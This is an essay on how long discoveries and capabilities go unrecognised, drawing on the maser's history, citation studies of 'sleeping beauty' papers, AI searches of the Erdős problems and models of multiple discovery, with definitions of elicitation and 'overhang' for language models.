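# How long a capability can go unrecognised before someone finds it

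## What counts as possible, found and recognised

People make some discoveries almost as soon as they become possible, and others only decades after everything needed for them was available. Historians of science and technology have long puzzled over such delays, which now also matter to people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system may have abilities that nobody has yet got it to show. The length of a delay depends on what counts as possible and what counts as found. The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and the forerunner of the laser, is a good case for clarifying both.

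A maser relies on stimulated emission, an effect that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. When radiation of the right frequency reaches a molecule that already holds extra energy, the molecule can release that energy as more radiation of exactly the same kind. In ordinary matter this has little effect, because more molecules are in the low-energy state, where they absorb radiation, than in the high-energy state, where they add to it. An amplifier needs more molecules in the high-energy state than in the low-energy one. It also helps to put the molecules in a cavity whose walls reflect the waves back through them repeatedly, a kind of feedback that radio engineers had used in their oscillators for decades.

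In April 1951 Charles Townes, a Columbia University physicist who had worked on radar during the war, saw how to use stimulated emission to make an amplifier, the maser. He would sort the high-energy molecules out of a beam of ammonia and send only those into a cavity. In a 1993 lecture, *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, Townes said that "none of the individual ideas behind the maser was new". The engineers who knew all about amplifiers had never heard of stimulated emission, and the physicists who knew about it weren't much interested in amplifiers.

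### Four dates

So how late was the maser? The answer needs four dates, and a *lag* is the time between any two of them.

The *feasibility date* is the earliest time a competent team could have made the discovery with the knowledge and tools then available. It is the least certain of the four dates. According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque's *Charles Hard Townes*, many of the maser's developers have said that somebody could have invented it as early as the 1920s, since physicists had all the necessary theory by 1916. In *The first laser*, Townes asked why nobody had invented lasers by about 1930, and the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* also dates the feasibility of a laser to the 1930s.

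These judgements rely on the physics, but the definition also requires that the tools existed. The first maser worked at a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, and according to the American Institute of Physics, good sources of such short waves existed only from about 1940. Cheap surplus radar equipment came later. Townes also recalled that a month before his idea he had heard a talk on a new way to focus molecular beams, which became "part of what made the maser possible". It seems too strict to call this machine barely late on those grounds, since an older way of focusing beams existed and a team in the 1930s could have tried visible light instead of microwaves. But the date when the maser became possible is uncertain by at least a decade, and anyone who surveys late inventions, as the writer Brian Potter has, faces the same problem in every case.

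Roots of Progress, in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, starts counting later, only when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. If the wait for the maser began around 1950, when the US Office of Naval Research was pressing Townes and others for beams of ever shorter wavelength, it lasted about four years. This later start is a fair basis for judging whether a delay is surprising, but it works less well for measuring the delay, because the lack of a buyer may be part of the explanation. Roots of Progress also lists research effort, communication and social taboos as causes, and reports no gap that its model fails to explain, but a model with that many causes could probably explain any gap.

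*Discovery* is the first time anyone produces or observes the capability. For the maser, that was April 1954, when Townes's student James Gordon got the device to work, not 1951, when Townes had the idea. The choice matters because ideas go back much further. Optica, the optical society, records that the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed amplifying light by stimulated emission in 1939 but did not pursue it. Any single date is also a simplification. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) describes the laser's invention as a process that lasted from September 1957, when Townes first wrote about it in his notebook, to December 1960.

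*Recognition* is the time when the relevant community learns of a discovery and sees its importance. Before the maser worked, two senior colleagues at Columbia, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, told Townes to stop wasting money on it. Townes recalled that visitors to the laboratory called it a cute idea and forgot it. Even when an oscillator was running, eminent physicists told him that its frequency could not be as sharp as he said. John von Neumann argued the point at a cocktail party, then conceded a quarter of an hour later. Gordon, one of the maser's builders, writes in *Reflections on the First Maser* that none of them could have imagined how much it would shape optical technology.

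The change came within about three years. In *Physical Review Records the Birth of the Laser Era*, Bloembergen (1993) recalls almost no known competition before 1955, apart from an independent effort in the Soviet Union. His 1956 design for a solid-crystal maser, which a group at Bell Labs demonstrated a few months later, led to rapid growth in research.

*Wide use* came much later, and arguably never for the maser. Radio telescopes used masers and atomic clocks still do, but Bloembergen judged that they never became commercially significant. Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in May 1960, and the semiconductor laser, used in disc players and fibre-optic networks, followed in 1962. The semiconductor laser became technologically important only in the 1980s, and manufacturers produced two hundred million of them in 1988 alone. Calling this family of inventions "twenty years late" could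 therefore refer to the wait from feasibility to discovery or the wait from discovery to wide use, and the two have quite different causes.

### Terms for language models

The same dates apply to AI, with the extra difficulty that engineers train a modern AI system rather than write out its abilities line by line, so they then have to find out what it can do.

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which training adjusts automatically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most expensive stage of training, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text. A base model is awkward to use as an assistant.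 Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

*Post-training* is further training that turns a base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps). Developers show the model examples of good responses, or let it try tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. A *scaffold* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

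*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A *capability* is something a system can be made to do reliably with modest effort, whether or not anyone has yet tried. By this definition, a capability can exist before anyone discovers it, just as clouds of gas in space were amplifying microwaves before any astronomer noticed. Townes thought astronomers' instruments were sensitive enough to have found these natural masers earlier, but astronomers were not looking at the frequencies where masers emit.

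"Modest effort" is vague, but the definition needs some limit of this kind. A language model assigns some tiny probability to an enormous range of texts, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its ability. If any nonzero probability were enough, almost every model would have almost every capability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model can produce within a finite budget, though researchers still disagree about where elicitation ends and the creation of a new ability begins.

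The amount of effort that counts also depends on who has the model. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model and change what it offers them. If the weights are open, anyone can add a scaffold or continue training the model, even years after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through further training, rather than by how it behaves at release.

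### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI use the word "overhang" for several kinds of unused potential, and confusing them leads to bad arguments.

A *hardware overhang* occurs when existing computers could run a much more capable program than anyone has yet written. Whoever found such a program could run it immediately on those computers, which is why some people expect that AI could advance in a sudden jump.

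An *elicitation overhang* is the gap between what people have so far got existing models to do and what those models could do with better prompts, scaffolds or further training.

The phrase "capability overhang" now often refers to abilities that are well known but little used, rather than ones nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, OpenAI found that a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) drew on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. Among active users of its business product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 12% had never tried search. The amount of reasoning is an imperfect proxy, as OpenAI admits, because a person with simple questions may not need more.

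The company's other statements from the same month change the meaning again. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what the systems can do with the value people get from them, while Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, compares people who take advantage of the tools with everybody else. All three versions describe a delay between the recognition of a capability and its wide use. OpenAI advertises search and data analysis, so customers' failure to use them is not evidence that the models have abilities nobody has recognised.

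### Waiting times

A simple model of waiting helps to compare delays across fields. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something not yet found will be found. Suppose it has a constant value r. Discoverers then find the same fraction of what is left each year, so the remainder shrinks the way a radioactive sample does. After t years the share still unfound is e^(−rt), and the mean wait is 1/r years.

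If the discovery rate r is constant at 5% a year, the mean wait is 20 years. Half the discoveries happen within 14 years, but some happen much later and raise the mean. The share still unfound is e^(−1), or 37%, after 20 years and 8% after 50. Because the rate is constant, a capability that has already gone unfound for 20 years will take another 20 on average.

We can learn very little about r from a single case. If the maser became feasible in 1930 and appeared in 1954, the natural estimate of r is 1/24, or about 4% a year. But the usual 95% confidence interval for one such observation runs from about 0.1% to 15% a year, which corresponds to a mean wait of anywhere from more than nine centuries to less than seven years.

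The chance of discovery in any given year also rose, from low to close to certain, once enough people knew what to look for. The idea for the maser arose independently at Columbia, at the University of Maryland and in Moscow within a few years, and everyone involved worked in microwave spectroscopy, a field that had barely existed before the war. In December 1958, Townes and Arthur Schawlow published an analysis of how to build a laser. Teams at half a dozen laboratories set to work, and five different lasers were running by the end of 1960, according to Bromberg.

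Rates also differ between undiscovered things, which can make a constant rate look like a falling one. If half the items in a group have a rate of 20% a year and half have a rate of 1%, nearly all the easy ones will have been found after 20 years, and the hard ones will make up 98% of what is left. The average rate will have dropped from 10.5% to 1.4%, even though each item's rate has stayed the same.

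### What the lists leave out

*Censoring* is the gap in the data left by things not yet found, whose full lag is unknown. It makes the average lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose 1,000 things become feasible on the same day, each with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and a historian looks back after 20 years. She finds about 632 discoveries with an average lag of 8.4 years, but the true average is 20 years. Her list can't include lags longer than 20 years because those things haven't been found yet. If she waits until year 50, the average on her list rises to 15.5 years, which is still too short.

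Medical researchers meet the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have a standard remedy. They count the years those patients have already survived. The historian could do likewise if she knew about the other 368 items: 632 discoveries divided by all the years of waiting, including the unfinished waits, gives back the correct 5%. Her trouble is that nobody keeps a register of undiscovered things. (Statisticians call this harder case truncation, and reserve "censoring" for cases where the number of missing items is known.)

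Asking experts to supply the register doesn't work well either. Townes described a panel of leading scientists and engineers whom President Franklin Roosevelt asked to name the most important technical fields of the next 25 years. Their 1937 report sensibly picked out plant breeding and synthetic rubber, but it left out nuclear energy, radar, jet aircraft and computers. It also left out antibiotics, which had been found but not yet recognised, as Alexander Fleming had done his work on them about eight years earlier.

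An average taken over famous delays may well be too long, even though censoring shortens it. People write about the maser partly because it seems to have come so late, and few record the inventions that arrived on time. The best protection against both errors is to choose the whole set before knowing how any of it turned out, and then to follow every member, including those that never come to anything. This is practical for scientific papers, which leave a dated record even if nobody reads them, but much less so for inventions.

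## Papers ignored for decades

Researchers who study neglected papers use citations as a stand-in for recognition. Every citing paper has a date, so they can count how often other authors cited a paper each year. The measure is imperfect because scientists can know a paper well without citing it, but no other record covers millions of discoveries.

### Drawing the line

In 1980 Eugene Garfield, whose company ran the Science Citation Index (a database of which papers cite which), suggested searching it systematically for discoveries that scientists had at first overlooked. He tried this by hand ten years later. Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, counted recognition as delayed when a paper drew no more than ten citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. About 20 of the 750 most cited papers of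 1945–1988, or roughly 3%, met this test. Because Garfield looked only at papers that had already succeeded, this figure doesn't measure how often a neglected paper becomes famous.

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched all 450,000 articles in the index's 1980 edition for papers with very few citations in their first five years and many in the next fifteen. "Many" meant at least 50, or ten times the journal's own 20-year impact factor. They found 60 such papers, or 1.3 in every 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

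*Sleeping Beauties in science* (Van Raan, 2004) introduced the name *sleeping beauty* for a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and that many authors then suddenly cite. It covered sleeps of five to ten years and excluded authors' citations of their own work. Sleep was deep if the paper averaged at most one citation a year, and less deep if it averaged between one and two. The paper counted as awake if it then received more than 20 citations in four years. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 woke after ten years of deep sleep and another 311 after ten years of less deep sleep.

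How common sleeping beauties are depends on the thresholds and the database used. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) applied both van Raan's and Garfield's rules to Garfield's own 1980 essay on delayed recognition. Other researchers had cited it only ten times by 2004, and it drew 20 citations between 2007 and 2010, so Mir and Ausloos class it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's rules. It fails Garfield's test, partly because he cited it himself 16 times in the first decade or so. The three main databases listed 45, 93 and 205 citations for the essay, and a paper can look neglected simply because a database has missed citations to it.

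### A score without thresholds

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a single score, the *beauty coefficient* B. Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives at age t, and let m be the age at which its yearly count peaks. Draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count at the peak:

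L(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) × t/m

B adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year, divided by that year's citations (or by 1, if there were none):

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (L(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

The *awakening time* is the age, up to m, at which the paper's point on the graph lies farthest from the line. The distance is

d(t) = |(c(m) − c(0)) × t − m × c(t) + m × c(0)| / √((c(m) − c(0))² + m²)

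A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 peaks at age 4, so the line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The shortfalls are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, which add up to B = 12. The distances from the line are 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 0. The awakening time is the year with the largest distance, which is year 3, the last year before the jump. If the paper had drawn two citations in each of years 1, 2 and 3, B would have been only 3, because early citations reduce the shortfalls, which are then divided by each year's citations. A paper whose citations climb steadily along the line scores zero, and one whose citations rise above the line early scores below zero.

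Ke and colleagues computed B for every paper with at least one citation in two collections: 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, which covers the natural and social sciences, and 384,649 in the journals of the American Physical Society. Most papers scored low and some scored very high, with no gap in the scores between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional", which is true of mild cases. For a paper with no citations before its peak year, B equals c(m) × (m − 1)/2. A paper with no citations up to age ten and seven at age eleven therefore scores 35, which puts it in the top 1%. Such a paper would not have made Glänzel and Garfield's list, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

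Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, some awakenings may be luck. Ke and colleagues used two simple models to test whether chance could explain the high scores among the physics papers. In the first, they reshuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and letting papers cite only earlier ones. The highest score was 30, whereas a real 1951 paper on manganese compounds scored 1,722. The second model used preferential attachment, the standard assumption that papers with many citations attract more. Each new reference went to an earlier paper with a probability proportional to one plus its existing citations, and again the scores covered a much smaller range than the real ones. So luck may account for mild cases but probably not extreme ones, at least in physics. Ke and colleagues left open whether a richer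 model that gives each paper its own quality would do better.

One extreme case is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, a founding text of the statistical method called principal component analysis. Its awakening date, when authors began to cite it in large numbers, is 2002. Harold Hotelling had independently developed the method in 1933, and it was a standard tool long before 2002, so the awakening date doesn't show when people recognised the idea.

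### How the chance of waking falls

The best figures on how often ignored papers are later recognised come from medicine. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, Van Raan and Winnink (2019) examined the citation histories of about 7.2 million papers. They defined sleep as an average of at most one citation a year, and waking as an average of at least five a year over the next five years. Among papers from 1980–2007, 5,247 woke after a five-year sleep and 4,281,407 with equally poor starts did not, a rate of about one in a thousand.

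Papers were much less often noticed after being ignored for a long time than after a short time. For papers from 1998–2002, the number noticed fell roughly as the inverse cube of the delay, from 1,568 after five years to 194 after ten.

This cube law implies a hazard rate. Say the number of papers that wake after u years is A/u³, for some constant A. The number still asleep at s years that will wake later is the sum of A/u³ over all u beyond s, which comes to A/(2s²). Dividing the number waking at s by the number still waiting gives

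(A/s³) ÷ (A/(2s²)) = 2/s

Among papers that will eventually wake, the yearly rate of waking is about 40% after 5 years, 20% after 10 and 10% after 20. These are rates at a given moment, and about 31% would wake over the whole of the sixth year because the rate falls during the year. The expected further wait grows the longer a paper sleeps, whereas under a constant hazard rate it would stay the same. A paper that has slept for s years and will eventually wake has, on average, another s years to go. The falling rate need not mean that any single paper's prospects get worse, since a mixture of easy and hard finds produces the same pattern.

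All this applies only to the one neglected paper in a thousand or so that is eventually recognised. A typical neglected paper has a tiny chance of recognition at any age, and the chance falls as the paper gets older. By a rough estimate from the counts in van Raan (2015), *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, about one in 850 physics papers with few or no citations in their first five years went on to average at least five a year over the following decade. For papers neglected for ten years, it was about one in 2,700.

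The 2/s formula is also rough because it rests on only two lengths of sleep, five and ten years, and on recent papers. In the early 1980s the number that woke fell with length of sleep with an exponent of about 1.7 instead of 3, and the same derivation then gives 0.7/s, or 14% a year after 5 years and 3.5% after 20. The categories overlap too, so the figure for each length can include papers that woke in other years. For example, a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10, 15, 11 and 10 counts as a sleeper of five, six and seven years. Van Raan and Winnink estimate that around 10,000 distinct papers slept for 5 to 20 years.

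The longest sleeps fit worst. Here are the counts for medical papers published in 1983–1987, beside what a cube law would predict from the first of them:

| Length of sleep | Papers that woke | Cube-law prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 410 | 410 |
| 10 years | 144 | 51 |
| 15 years | 39 | 15 |
| 20 years | 43 | 6 |
| 25 years | 41 | 3 |

The numbers stop falling beyond 15 years. One likely reason is that the medical literature grew by about 3% a year, which made five citations a year easier to reach in 2010 than in 1990. The fatter tail means that more of the papers still asleep at 20 years will awaken later, so the yearly chance at that point is probably below 10%. The finding that the chance falls is fairly secure, but the estimate of its level after 20 years is not. The database begins in 1980, so it cannot show sleeps as long as Pearson's.

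Better access to the literature has not ended the problem. The share of medical papers that attracted attention only after being ignored for five years doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then stopped rising. By 2007 it was about the same as in 1987.

### What wakes a paper

Often the new readers come from another field. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores drew at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then physicists used his data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the data became a standard benchmark. Van Raan describes a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms that drew little interest for almost 15 years, until researchers working on graphene, the carbon equivalent,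 took it up.

Other papers were not widely used until a new tool became available. In 1951 Thomas Anderson published a way of drying specimens for the electron microscope without flattening them. Garfield reports Anderson as saying that everyone knew of the method because he had shown the pictures at meetings in America and Europe. Few adopted it until the scanning electron microscope became practical in the late 1960s. The delay in citations therefore reflects the time before wide use, since the relevant community had recognised the method long before. Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on adrenaline receptors is a better example of resistance to an idea. One journal rejected it, and Ahlquist thought colleagues ignored it because it conflicted with what they had believed about adrenaline since 1890.

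Inventors sometimes find a use for a paper while scientists are still ignoring it. Van Raan and Winnink found 5,247 medical papers with five-year sleeps. Patents cite 663 of them, and 313 of those were cited in a patent during the sleep. Among the papers cited in patents, the share cited this early rose from about a quarter for papers from the 1980s to 70–80% for papers from the 2000s. These figures don't show that a patent citation ends a paper's sleep, because the number of patents that cite research has grown, some of the references come from patent examiners rather than inventors, and scientists' interest tends to grow slowly before the sudden rise.

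### Conclusions nobody had drawn

Published papers can also together imply a discovery that nobody has made. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C. But if the two groups never cite each other, and no third paper cites them together, quite possibly nobody has read both.

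Swanson's first example was fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that patients with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood. Swanson published the medical argument connecting them in 1986. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found no citation links that would reveal the connection. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reported that a later controlled trial in 32 patients found that fish oil might improve their tolerance of cold.

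By 1996 there were seven such examples. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes software that lists the words shared by the titles of two sets of medical papers. An expert then judges which of those words are meaningful. One of Swanson's searches linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting results.

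We can't tell from seven hand-picked successes how many undrawn conclusions exist or what share of them would prove true. There may be many, though, because a thousand specialties make almost half a million pairs, and nobody is responsible for reading across most of them. The relevant lag in these cases runs from feasibility to discovery. The feasibility date is usually hard to find, but here it is easy because it is the day the second of the two premises was published.

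### Solved problems on an open list

Swanson's software had only titles to go on, but computers can now read the papers themselves, and a good test of this comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, where "open" means in practice that at least one professional has searched for a published solution and failed to find one. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that one evening in October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem from the site, and it pointed him to a published solution.

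Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then ran the model GPT-5 over every problem still marked open, 685 of them at the end of that month. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they report finding published full solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. About 1.5% of the list had therefore been fully solved without the site's users knowing.

People missed these solutions for ordinary reasons. Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1958 whether a certain kind of region in the plane always casts a short enough shadow in some direction (problem 1043). Christian Pommerenke answered the question in 1961, in a side comment between two theorems, and the main work behind his answer was in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of his 1961 paper didn't mention the comment, so the solution went unrecognised for 64 years. The solution to problem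 515 dates from 1984, in a paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and never mentions Erdős. A 256-page survey had noted the connection on page 27.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 200 candidate answers graded, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and 13 were correct and meaningful. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia had located five of these and had worked out the other three itself before human checkers found the earlier versions. One problem's answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that it settled the problem. Checking the literature took the team longer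 than checking the mathematics. They concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

That conclusion holds for the problems the searches resolved, and such searches resolve the easy ones first. By February 2026 AI tools had helped to settle around 100 Erdős problems, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), and Scientific American reports that most of the help was literature search. Adamczewski and Bloom still counted 652 open problems that August in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some of the recent solutions are also new. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who has no advanced training, used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro to get one for a problem that leading mathematicians had failed to solve.

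### Ideas that never reached print

The citation figures all count from publication, so they measure how long a discovery takes to be recognised and leave out everything that nobody had yet thought of or bothered to write down. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) distinguishes *premature* discoveries, which scientists ignore when they appear, from *postmature* ones, which in retrospect they could have made earlier. Sleeping beauties are all premature discoveries, so the one-in-a-thousand figure and the falling chance of waking can't be used to estimate how many postmature discoveries there are or how long they take to be made.

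The objection is right, and the Erdős cases strengthen it. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found the seemingly new solutions years ago, but never published them because they did not seem important enough. If so, some discoveries have no recorded date. B can also miss the neglect of part of a paper, such as Pommerenke's side comment. Citation counts apply to whole papers, so mathematicians could have cited his regularly for its theorems while overlooking the comment.

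Still, the citation record gives a lower limit on the time from feasibility to recognition, because a discovery must have been feasible by the day it was published. The wait after publication also ought to be the easier stage, since someone has already done the work and the rest of the field only has to read it. Discoveries that nobody has made yet probably sometimes wait as long, although they have an advantage over a forgotten paper because several people may be working towards the same idea at once. Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which drew no citations for ten years. String theorists then came upon the same phenomenon independently, and a colleague remembered only afterwards that Romans had already described it.

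## Discoveries made independently by several people

Sociologists of science call a discovery a *multiple* when two or more people or groups make it independently. The usual example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out. When several people find something at about the same time, it probably became possible not long before, so the timing suggests a short delay.

Suppose people discover a particular thing at random moments but at a steady average rate, called the hazard rate. The chance that a second person finds it within a year of the first is about 5% if the average rate is one discovery every 20 years, and 63% if it is one every year. Near ties are therefore much more likely when discoveries are frequent, and in that case the first discovery usually doesn't take long either.

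Using the gap between independent discoveries to estimate how long a capability went unrecognised relies on a weak assumption, that the rate of discovery is steady. The groups that thought of the maser did so at nearly the same time because they all belonged to the same new field. Timing like this shows when people started looking, and the capability may have been feasible much earlier.

### Lists of multiples

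In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, in a paper called *Are Inventions Inevitable?* By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had examined 264. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A discovery is feasible once the knowledge and tools exist, but attention can come much later, and a list of multiples doesn't show how much later.

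In 1961 Merton had proposed a bolder hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only those made once need special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The hypothesis is hard to test, because anyone can claim that a discovery made once would have been made again if it hadn't been published.

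The lists also include discoveries made years apart, since Merton counted scientists who unknowingly repeated old work. *Re-inventing Willis* gives an extreme case, the mathematics of branching processes, which describes how family lines multiply or die out. Different people worked it out at least seven times between the 1840s and 1944, at intervals of three to almost fifty years. Such rare cases show how long the next discovery takes, which is normally unknown because the first publication stops everyone else. Here each version was so obscure that others still made the discovery independently, about once every 16 years on average and more often towards the end.

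Merton also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many people must work on a problem to make a discovery likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut "wasteful duplication" down to one or two grants per problem, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

### Estimating how many were missed

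If some things have two discoverers and others have one, presumably some have none. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to work out how many. He pictured 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each grabbing an apple at random. On average, 368 apples are grabbed by one person, 264 by two or more, and 368 by nobody. The 264 matches the size of Merton's list, but only because Price started with 1,000 apples, and nobody can count how many discoveries there are to be made.

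The general version is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events fall on the same target. If each findable thing has on average m discoverers, the share with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

and the share with none is e^(−m). Merton's list contains only things found at least twice, but the proportions within it are enough to estimate m. His 264 multiples had 682 discoverers, or 2.58 each, and a Poisson distribution restricted to two or more has that average when m is about 1.4. The share missed is then 25%.

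A quicker method uses the ratio of triplets to doublets, which is m/3 in a Poisson distribution. Merton had 51 triplets and 179 doublets, which makes m about 0.85 and the share missed 43%. The table shows why this estimate differs from the first, although the two should agree.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Predicted if m = 1.4 | Predicted if m = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 159 | 490 |
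| 1 | not listed | 223 | 419 |
| 2 | 179 | 156 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

Merton's list has more discoveries made by six or more people than either estimate of m predicts. These raise the average number of discoverers, which raises the first estimate of m. No single m fits the whole list, and the natural explanation is that m varies from problem to problem, with a few problems attracting many people and most attracting very few.

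This variation raises the share missed. Suppose half of all findable things have m = 0.2 and the other half m = 2.6. The average is still 1.4, but the share missed is 45% instead of 25%, because the neglected half contributes almost all the misses. Merton's counts even set a minimum. Write f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the expected numbers of things with no, one, two and three discoverers. For any mixture of values of m,

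f₁ ≥ 2f₂² / (3f₃) and f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Merton's list has 179 doublets and 51 triplets, which under the model implies that at least 419 things were found once and at least 490 were never found, about 42% of the total. If the model is right and the list is a fair sample of multiples, the higher estimate of the share missed is the better one. The list may well not be a fair sample, since historians probably notice a discovery with six claimants more readily than one with two.

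The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same model to several lists. He estimated m at 1.2 for Ogburn and Thomas's cases, 1.4 for Merton's and 0.8 for 579 multiples he collected himself. These values imply that 30%, 25% and 45% of findable things were missed, respectively. Simonton took the low values as evidence for chance and against inevitability. His argument has some merit. For 95% of findable things to have at least one discoverer, m would have to be about 3, and triplets would then be as common as doublets. On Merton's list, doublets outnumber triplets by more than three to one.

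Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. They compared four sets of multiples: Merton's list, Simonton's full collection of 1,434, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 from a search of highly cited papers. In all four, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. They accept that this contradicts the chance model but think it supports Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. It's hard to see why, because many people can solve the same few problems however many others go unsolved. Their standard of independence also looks generous. They count Rosalind Franklin's account of DNA's double helix as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of her data.

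A more basic difficulty is that the Poisson model assumes every search ends at a fixed time, whether or not anyone has succeeded, whereas real searchers tend to stop when they hear that someone else has made the discovery. Suppose instead that each undiscovered thing has a hazard rate r, and that after the first discovery the others keep searching for w years until they hear about it. The number of extra discoverers then has a Poisson distribution with mean rw, and the ratio of triplets to doublets is rw/2. Merton's counts make rw about 0.57. If the news takes a year to spread, r is 0.57 a year, the average wait is less than two years, and every discovery is eventually made. The same 51 triplets and 179 doublets are therefore consistent with two-fifths of discoveries being missed or with none being missed. Telling these cases apart requires some record of the discoveries that only one person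 made.

### Counting everything in a field

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy brings together several studies of the question. The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who in 1966 asked 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever "anticipated" their work, or scooped them. Of those who answered, 63% said yes, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said that someone had already scooped their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the chance of being scooped over a whole project is about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 63%, because at that rate a scientist would have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once in about 40 projects.

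Hill and Stein (2020) had better data because they did not have to rely on anyone's memory. Biologists who work out the three-dimensional structure of a protein normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database, before they publish, and the deposit usually stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished work on the same or a closely related protein. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. The figure leaves out teams that heard of a rival and gave up before depositing anything, so the share with competing teams was presumably higher.

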